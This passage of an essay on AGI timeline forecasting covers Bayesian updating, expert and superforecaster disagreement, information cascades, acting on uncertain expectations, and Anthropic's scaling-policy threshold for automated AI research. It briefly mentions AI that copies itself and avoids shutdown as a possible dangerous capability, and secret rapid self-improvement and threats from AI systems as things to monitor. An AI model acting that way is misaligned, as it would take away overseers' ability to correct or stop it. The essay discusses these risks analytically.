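The latest change is much harder to judge. In August, Lifland gave even the Automated Coder only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Suppose he also gave a 10% chance to AGI before 2028, which is harder to reach but allows six more months. Moving from 10% to 50% raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the new evidence would need to be nine times as likely if AGI is coming before 2028 as if it isn't. To reach 35% or 65%, the ends of the team's range, it would need to be about 5 or 17 times as likely.

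METR's estimate that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress surprised the team, but a surprising result doesn't have to favour one explanation. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that much of the acceleration could have come from extra computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to give its researchers when they become more productive. In one model, if that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, it alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

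Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of using an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

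These points make the likelihood ratio smaller. If the evidence is only three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, a 10% belief that AGI is near should rise to 25%. Tadepalli's best argument is that an AI that is superb at AI research might still lack the data it needs to master medicine or law. METR studied the automation of AI research, so people who expected progress to stall between AI research and other fields learned little from its report about whether it would.

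Mowshowitz thinks the November changes were in the right direction, though he worries some people are overreacting. His main complaint is that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the speed of their own progress for months, and he asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. Carlsmith makes the same complaint, and it fits the AI Futures Project quite well. In April the team wrote that company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than the team did, but that it gave their claims little weight. Waiting for an outside evaluator was defensible, since company staff have reasons to exaggerate. But if the team thought such an evaluator was likely to confirm the claims, it should have moved its forecast part of the way in April.

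### The same panelists, nine months apart

LEAP asked the same question in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds. Panelists spread their probability over Nate Silver's scale of AI's effect on society by 2040, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century and level 9 is one of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, and made the same comparison for members of the public:

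| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved furthest and halved their distance from the experts. In 2025 they most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century". The share of experts who picked "technology of the century" as most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

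Individual answers moved up and down more than the averages show. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Among 264 people, that is about 40 who rose and 29 who fell, a difference that chance could easily produce. Many of the 29 probably couldn't remember their first answer and made up a new one, since it seems unlikely that so many well-informed people concluded from those nine months that AI would matter far less than they had thought. Such noise mostly cancels out in an average, so the panel's average change is a better guide to how the evidence affected beliefs than any one member's change.

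We can't tell whether the panel changed its forecasts enough, because that depends on what its members had already expected. Someone who foresaw the new models in 2025 had no reason to change their forecast when the models arrived.

### Are the dates always pushed back?

Sceptics often say that the predicted date of AGI retreats as we approach it. Kokotajlo's forecasts support this for one period. His median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026.

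The charge fails over any longer period. Kokotajlo's median was about fifty years away in 2018 and is now about one year away. Lifland's has come forward by three decades since 2021. Both men have moved their dates both earlier and later, and when they shortened them in April, they subtitled the post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Earlier dates aren't more likely to be correct, and a forecaster who revises in both directions can still be wrong.

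Bayes' rule also requires forecasts to move somewhat later as time passes without AGI. A forecast might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2040. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster rules out the first 20% and rescales the remaining 80% to total 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 then falls from 50% to 37.5%. If the chances are spread evenly from 2031 to 2040, the median moves from the end of 2030 to early 2034, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

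### When a date passes

The more confident a forecast was, the more a miss counts against the forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about sending weapons to Ukraine. Under one, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Under the other, it has no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, the first is still 48.5% likely after three new types of weapon and no nuclear attack. People who mocked the worriers after the third weapon therefore had hardly any more reason to than before the first.

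The same arithmetic applies to AI. If one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gave it 1%, its failure to arrive by then favours the second forecaster by only 99 to 80. If the first had said 90%, it would favour the second by almost ten to one.

Repeated misses should count heavily when each forecast was confident and covered a new period. If one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance in each of five successive periods, and a rival gives it 5% each time, the first has given a 1 in 32 chance to AGI arriving in none of them, and the rival has given that result a 77% chance. If it happens and we trusted them equally at the start, we should now favour the rival by about 25 to 1. But if five friends all name 2027 for the same reasons and the year passes without AGI, that is closer to one miss than to five.

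None of Kokotajlo's medians has passed yet, though the earliest, 2027, soon will. He held it from late 2022 to early 2025, so his critics can point to revisions but not to a missed median. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, such an explosion before 2029 would favour his view over Erdil's by 2.5 to 1, and if none happened, that would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1.

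Even that test has a loophole, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. If companies or governments do, a missed date won't count against the forecasts. This is fair, since the team is also asking for a slowdown and shouldn't be penalized if one happens. But the team should say before 2028 how much of a slowdown would cancel the forecasts, because afterwards it could cite almost any regulation as an excuse.

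## What do agreement and disagreement among informed people show?

Suppose a hundred well-informed people all expect AGI at about the same time. Their agreement is strong evidence if each worked out the date separately, but weak if ninety-nine of them heard it from the hundredth. Most real agreement falls somewhere in between.

The formula for correlated forecasting questions also applies to people. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then n people are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.3, ten people are worth about 2.7 independent people and a hundred are worth about 3.3, so the other ninety add little. If each person's guess typically misses by ten years, the average of 100 independent guesses would miss by about one year, but with r = 0.3 it would miss by about five and a half. Adding one equally accurate person with independent errors would help a group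 of ten more than adding ninety people whose errors share the group's correlation.

The value r = 0.3 is only an illustration, but people who read the same papers and work for the same companies surely share some errors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI progress will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. At r = 0.3, their opinions would count as about three independent ones, hardly more than the opinions of a hundred of them would. These employees have seen models and data that outsiders haven't, so even three such opinions deserve attention. But a list of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed.

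Independent agreement can also justify more confidence than any one person has. Suppose two people start at even odds of AGI by 2035, and each finds evidence that doubles those odds, so both say 67%. If they found different evidence, someone who hears from both should go to 80%. If they read the same report, that person should still say 67%.

### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

A crowd can also go wrong when everyone has their own evidence. In a simple model of what economists call an information cascade, people take turns choosing between two answers, A and B, which start out equally likely to be right. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and can see earlier people's choices but not their clues.

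The first person follows her clue, and so does the second, assuming he trusts his own clue when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first. But if both choose A, the third should choose A even if his clue points to B, because two clues outweigh one. Others then can't infer his clue from his choice, so the fourth person and everyone after her are in the same position he was.

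The first two people are both right 4/9 of the time, both wrong 1/9 of the time and split the rest of the time. A split starts the process again, so the group ends up right four times as often as wrong. It therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, whether it has a thousand members or a million. If 101 people instead voted in secret using only their own clues, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 3,000.

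Stating probabilities instead of choices can prevent this. After two people have chosen A, a third would give A a probability of 89% if their own clue also points to A, and 67% if it points to B, so listeners can infer the clue from the number. This is a good argument for putting numbers on beliefs, but the practice works only if listeners know how much of each number came from other people.

### Counting the same evidence twice

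In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report AI timelines have worked one out for themselves. Listeners may mistake these reports for independent findings when they all come from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

Clarke's remedy depends on distinguishing an independent impression, which is what someone would believe from their own reading of the evidence, from an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other people think. The all-things-considered view is usually more accurate, but when people share only that view, others count the same evidence twice.

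Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. Alice reads a report that doubles her odds, which takes her to 33%. Bob hasn't read it but trusts Alice, so he also moves to 33%. Carol hears 33% from both, assumes that each has found different evidence, and doubles her odds twice, to 50%. If Alice then hears Carol's 50% and treats it as new evidence, she multiplies her own odds by four and reaches 67%, although the report justified only 33%. Bob and Carol could have prevented this by saying which part of their estimates came from other people.

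One reader of Clarke's post remembered hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach some new capability. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and those the reader questioned traced it back to Demis Hassabis. The prediction turned out to be right, but they were all repeating one person's opinion. Another reader warned that we may think a technical argument has persuaded us when we are really trusting the speaker, who may not have mentioned the reasons on the other side.

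In October 2022, Clarke also surveyed 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next. Some of these people's views rest on similar assumptions, so there were fewer independent sources than names. The survey probably understates how much people defer, because the respondents were volunteers and these forums admire thinking for oneself. Those who deferred to Cotra adopted her mistakes, such as expecting algorithms to improve more slowly than they did.

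Kokotajlo's forecast of August 2026 shows the same thing on a small scale. Partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, he used a doubling time of 5 months instead of 3.5, which moved the date from his simple calculation about six months later. A reader who averages his forecast with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice. But Kokotajlo explained this change, so a careful reader can redo the calculation with 3.5 months.

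Deferring to others is often right. Someone who has spent an hour on AI timelines should expect people who have spent years on them to know more, and in the 2022 tournament the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. But someone who adopts a forecast without knowing the reasons for it can't tell what new evidence should change it. And if everybody defers, nobody contributes evidence for others to use, so a community needs some people who report their own impressions even when those are less accurate than the group's average.

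People can also conform by rejecting an opponent's views. Another commenter gave the example of Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning. If AI safety researchers are used to dismissing him, hearing him say that deep learning can't produce AGI may make them more confident that AGI is near.

### Paying people to persuade each other

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, domain experts and superforecasters could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median domain expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

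Some participants blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the question by then. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who believed that AI could not understand causality. McCluskey referred this person to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the objection began to look solvable. But he suspected that the person had other objections that they never got to discuss.

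The format can't explain why people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing more about AI would not make someone more worried about nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", a study that opponents carry out together. The 22 participants were 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

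The sceptics and the worried group forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics contributed little to that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

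The organisers also asked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. They scored each crux by how much its answer should be expected to change people's estimates. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance might think a crux has a 20% chance of a "yes" answer. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% after a "yes" and raise it to 29.7% after a "no". The institute counts such a crux as at least 5% as informative as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a crux that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

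The answer to a question can change both sides' views without bringing them together. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

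Such questions are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Each side's present belief already equals the average of the beliefs it might hold later. If both sides also agree on how likely each answer is, learning the answer will not change the gap between them on average, unless the sceptics might end up more worried than their opponents. A good crux must therefore be a question on which the two sides already make different predictions, and these two groups made similar predictions about much of the near future. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effects on the economy in the next few years were not strong cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

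One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that new evidence has appeared. This inference is reasonable for any one person, but if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, the group may ignore evidence that would have persuaded each member alone.

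The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how most informed people would respond to months of argument. But it makes it hard to believe that the two sides disagree simply because they haven't listened to each other.

### Do people disagree about AI's abilities or its effects?

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate for the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

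Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction among economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and for each level of progress. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2020s was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid.

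Karger and colleagues then divided the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI progress | 4.9% |
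| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI progress | 0.3% |

The economists' disagreement is therefore almost entirely about AI's effects. Their forecasts differ by much less than the range of outcomes each economist considers plausible. If one forecasts growth of 2% and another forecasts 3%, each probably thinks the other could easily be right.

Economists disagree about AI's abilities, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, this 13-point difference in probability changes the expected growth rate by about 0.13 points. But economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself commonly differ by more than a point. The question of abilities would matter far more to someone who thought rapid progress would bring growth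 of 30% a year.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, even though economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, so some disagreement about abilities is counted as disagreement about effects. By a rough estimate, this accounts for two of the 16 percentage points, which doesn't overturn the result. People may also have imagined different abilities when they read the same description.

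The sample is a bigger worry, because only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group chosen for being well known. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now" in July 2026. Some economists may have become more worried since the survey closed, or the signatories may be different people from those who answered it.

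People who study AI for a living can disagree about what AI will be able to do. Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power, each improvement speeds up the next, and years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks this is unlikely within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed on, including that society needs a serious plan whichever of them is right.

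### Opponents who agree about the next few years

In July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the two teams published eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI might soon match experts on most existing tests and still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029, that nobody had solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid self-improvement.

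Some of this agreement comes from definitions. Both teams accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply, so it would almost by definition change society. They still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming.

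Agreement between opponents is usually stronger evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents share fewer errors. But these opponents all based their judgments on the AI of 2025. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Ten months after the statement appeared, OpenAI published the solution its agents had found to the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics isn't laboratory science, and people chose the problem, but the forecast already looks much too cautious.

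Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think the deeper dispute is between worldviews. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that a response by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, talked past them. One crux for Alexander is whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed this because they think the main obstacles are outside the AI, in the time it takes to test products, change laws and reorganise companies, and that no improvement in the AI's design will remove them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, denying that advanced AI would be slow to spread or that its progress has strict speed limits.

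People with different worldviews can draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence. When Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its work it delegates to AI, Narayanan saw no sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. He pointed out that many companies still need engineers even though AI already writes nearly all their code, and he expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat other evidence from Anthropic as a sign that full automation is close.

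Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more doubtful of their view, because the view is about how slowly society adopts AI, not how capable AI becomes. This is consistent, but then only evidence about adoption can count against much of what they believe. They did make two predictions about AI's abilities: that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best bots have since matched professional forecasters, so the forecasting prediction may soon be seriously tested.

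### Where the starting points come from

Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. The second and third are partly about which past events to compare AI with. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

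Two people can give very different estimates even if they disagree only about which comparison fits. Suppose both think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI is like past technologies and 50% if it is like the arrival of a more intelligent species. One gives the second comparison a weight of 40%, so her overall estimate is 20%. The other gives it a weight of 1 in 2,500, so his is 0.12%. These are the two groups' final figures.

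Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of proof on people who call the transformation inevitable. They are right about inevitability, but a burden of proof doesn't help us choose between 10% and 40%. Low probabilities need reasons too, and someone who says 0.12% is claiming to be almost certain it won't happen. The growth curves that sceptics favour can also produce wrong forecasts. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth in any technology eventually levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would stabilise at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

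People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This helps explain why the groups differ, but it doesn't show which is right, because the superforecasters were also a selected group, chosen for their success on short-term questions.

### When equals disagree

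Philosophers think about such disputes using a simple case from David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. Most people think both should become much less sure of their answers. Adam Elga defended the rule that we should give an equal's opinion the same weight as our own. Other philosophers reply that whoever reasoned correctly may keep their original confidence, since the evidence hasn't changed.

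AI is a harder case because nobody has a record of forecasting AGI that would show who counts as an equal. Elga also thought his rule had little force in disputes over many connected questions, because each side can cite what it sees as the other's mistakes on related questions as a reason not to treat the other as an equal. This describes the dispute between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" well, but it also gives both sides a convenient reason not to change their views.

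Before he saw the tournament's results, Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%. He would have lowered it further, but McCluskey's account convinced him that many participants had relied on arguments he had already considered and rejected. How other people reasoned is relevant evidence, though most of us find our opponents' arguments worse than our own.

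People who want to compromise between two estimates must still choose how to average them. For estimates of 20% and 0.12%, the ordinary average is about 10%, which is proportionally closer to the higher estimate. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. This method gives a tenfold difference in odds the same weight at any level.

Giving the other side some chance of being right also changes the sceptics' estimate proportionally far more than the worried group's. If the worried group gave the sceptics an even chance of being right, its estimate would fall by half, from 20% to about 10%. If the sceptics gave the worried group just a 5% chance, their estimate would rise ninefold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. The median sceptic's estimate actually rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over those eight weeks, about as much as if the sceptics had given the worried group a one in a thousand chance of being right.

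## How can people act on a strong but uncertain expectation?

Someone who thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving within five years may still be right to spend much of their time preparing for it, because the best choice depends on both how likely each future is and how much difference their effort would make in it.

Suppose a researcher can work on problems that matter if AGI comes early or on problems that matter if it comes late. She gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival 80%. A month of her work is worth 3 units if AGI comes early, because few other people will be ready, and 1 unit if it comes late, because many others will have had time to join in. The expected value is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for work aimed at early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at late arrival.

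If every month of work were worth as much as the one before, she should put all her effort into the late case unless the chance of early arrival were above 25%. But the first months on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones. If the value of her work grows with the logarithm of the time she spends, she should divide her time between the early and late cases in the ratio of 0.6 to 0.8, which gives the early case 43%. If the value grows with the square root of the time, the early case should get 36%.

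The value of 3 units applies only if she has time to help. If she needs three years to produce anything useful and AGI arrives in two, her work on the early case is worth nothing, and she should spend all her time on the late one. If she has enough time in half of the early futures, the expected value falls to 0.3 and the share to 27% under the logarithmic rule. Becoming convinced that AGI is very close can therefore be a reason to work on the futures in which it arrives later.

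People with different timelines can also reach similar plans. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart, but both gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Both should therefore support any precaution worth taking at 10%. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends preparing now, even though experts disagreed about how likely it was that automated AI research would speed up dramatically and produce extremely dangerous systems.

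### Careers, savings and gifts

Career choices involve longer delays. Suppose someone can take a job now that does 1 unit of good a year, or spend five years on a doctorate and then do 2 units a year. He thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will make his work irrelevant after 4 years and a 40% chance that it will do so after 25. The expected value of the job is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 25 = 12.4 units, and that of the doctorate is 0.4 × 2 × 20 = 16. The doctorate is the better choice even though AGI will probably arrive before he finishes. But if work done in the early case is worth three times as much, the job's expected value rises to 17.2 units and it becomes the better choice.

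Short timelines generally favour jobs that use skills a person already has, while long ones favour degrees and slow promotion through large institutions. Advice that mentions only the median date can easily be wrong for a particular person, because the best choice also depends on when they would be most useful.

Savings are a simpler test of whether people act on their beliefs. On a podcast, Elon Musk said that saving for retirement would be irrelevant if any of the predictions he had been discussing came true. Business Insider then asked its newsletter readers whether they would stop saving. According to *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, about 200 replied, and roughly 94% said they would stick to their savings plans. These readers chose to answer, so they may not be typical even of the newsletter's audience. Their answers also reveal little about when they expect transformative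 AI, because even someone who thinks Musk could well be right should usually keep saving.

For example, imagine a person who will work for 40 years and be retired for 20. If we ignore interest and state pensions, and assume that each extra dollar matters less the more she spends, she should save a third of her income to spend the same amount every year. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will make her savings worthless to her, because everyone is either rich or dead. With logarithmic returns to spending, she should save 26% of her income. Even if the chance were 80%, she should still save 9%.

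Someone who expects transformative AI might have reason to save more than usual if AI takes over most paid work but owners of shares and property still collect an income. A pension fund would then be worth more to her than it is today. That expectation is a reason to stop saving only if savings will stop mattering when wages do.

In forum discussions, people who expect AGI soon describe a range of choices. One was still saving for retirement but spending more freely and throwing more parties for loved ones. Another had given up a goal of saving 70% of their income and settled for less. Some ask whether to buy a home or have children. These accounts don't show how common any choice is, because people who have changed their lives have more to write about.

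Donors have to decide when to give as well as what to support. If $100 earns 7% a year, it becomes $197 in ten years. If a donor sees a 40% chance that the money will come too late to help, the expected value of waiting is $118, so giving now is better only if that chance is above 49% or if today's opportunities are better. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a forum debate from February 2025, one participant asked why capital should stop being useful at all. Another, Jackson Wagner, had read the original argument as advice for giant donors such as Open Philanthropy more than for individuals. A donor that large may run out of good projects if it tries to spend everything quickly, whereas an individual's gift is too small to cause that problem.

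Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, divides its money between worldviews, an approach it calls "worldview diversification". It funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as work on AI. A funder that only multiplied probabilities by stakes might give nearly everything to AI. If the early case in the first example were worth 3,000 units instead of 3, its expected value would be 600 against 0.8. Setting aside a budget for each worldview keeps the whole allocation from depending on one enormous and doubtful estimate, but the funder will spend too little on AI if that estimate is right.

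### A trigger instead of a date

A rule can also take effect when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Suppose a government wants AI companies to adopt much stronger security by January 2030. People who expect AGI in 2028 will call this too late, and people who expect it in 2060 will call it wasteful. Both groups might accept a rule that requires the measures once AI can do most of the companies' research, because people who think that is decades away would expect companies to spend nothing on the measures until then.

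Some of the disagreement remains, because companies have to start building the security before they need it. Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met, and companies may prefer not to notice that it has.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a trigger of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires all of the following:

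- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

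Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows 9-fold. In a year at double the rate, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

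Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work once it meets the threshold, and to have AI search the records for security threats, including threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and write reports that at least one outside expert will review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state could not steal and misuse a model. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

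Earlier versions of the policy went further, committing Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) replaced them in February, after more than two years' experience, arguing that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. This is a real problem, but because of it the new version doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything when the threshold is met. Anthropic had also already begun some of the planned measures, having launched the ambitious security projects by April, when it clarified the definition of the threshold. Because Anthropic sets the threshold itself, it can also change it, and it published five versions of the policy between late February and early July.

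Anthropic's support for a pause is also conditional. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would favour one if several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Laboratories that each promise to stop if the others do could all stop or all continue without breaking their promises, so someone would have to bring them together and check that they comply. Fortune was sceptical, pointing to the race between the laboratories and to the share sales that three of them were preparing.

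### Counting what has not happened yet

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amended prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic made this determination "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the announcement, it had said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. This doesn't contradict the announcement, which concerned the company's future progress rather than a single model.

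Others thought Anthropic might have reached the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. She based this view, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), on METR's public findings and the wording of the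 policy.

The best argument for letting expectations count toward a trigger for action is that measurements come late. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. If the pace of progress has doubled, a company that waits six months for confirmation lets its effective computing power grow 9-fold, as much as in a normal year. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Since security measures take time to build, a trigger based only on observed progress could easily go off too late.

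But a trigger that counts expectations brings back the dispute it is supposed to avoid, because people who disagree about timelines will also disagree about what a test will measure next year, even if they can agree on what it measured last month. The policy's definition also gives no probability or deadline for the expected doubling, so read literally, it could cover someone who thinks a doubling by 2040 is slightly more likely than not. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

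Outsiders can't check the forecast either, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside checks are worth having, because when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

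Anthropic has reasons both to promote its progress and to emphasize the risks. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion. Investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one warns that Anthropic's staff may lose the ability to understand and control parts of their own work.

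Expectations seem a good basis for cheap precautions that a company can reverse, such as keeping better records, because the company loses little if the expectation is wrong. For expensive measures, it would help to have an outside body judge the evidence, because a company has more reason to deny reaching a threshold when reaching it would be expensive. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge all frontier developers, and suggests that earlier thresholds could trigger milder measures.

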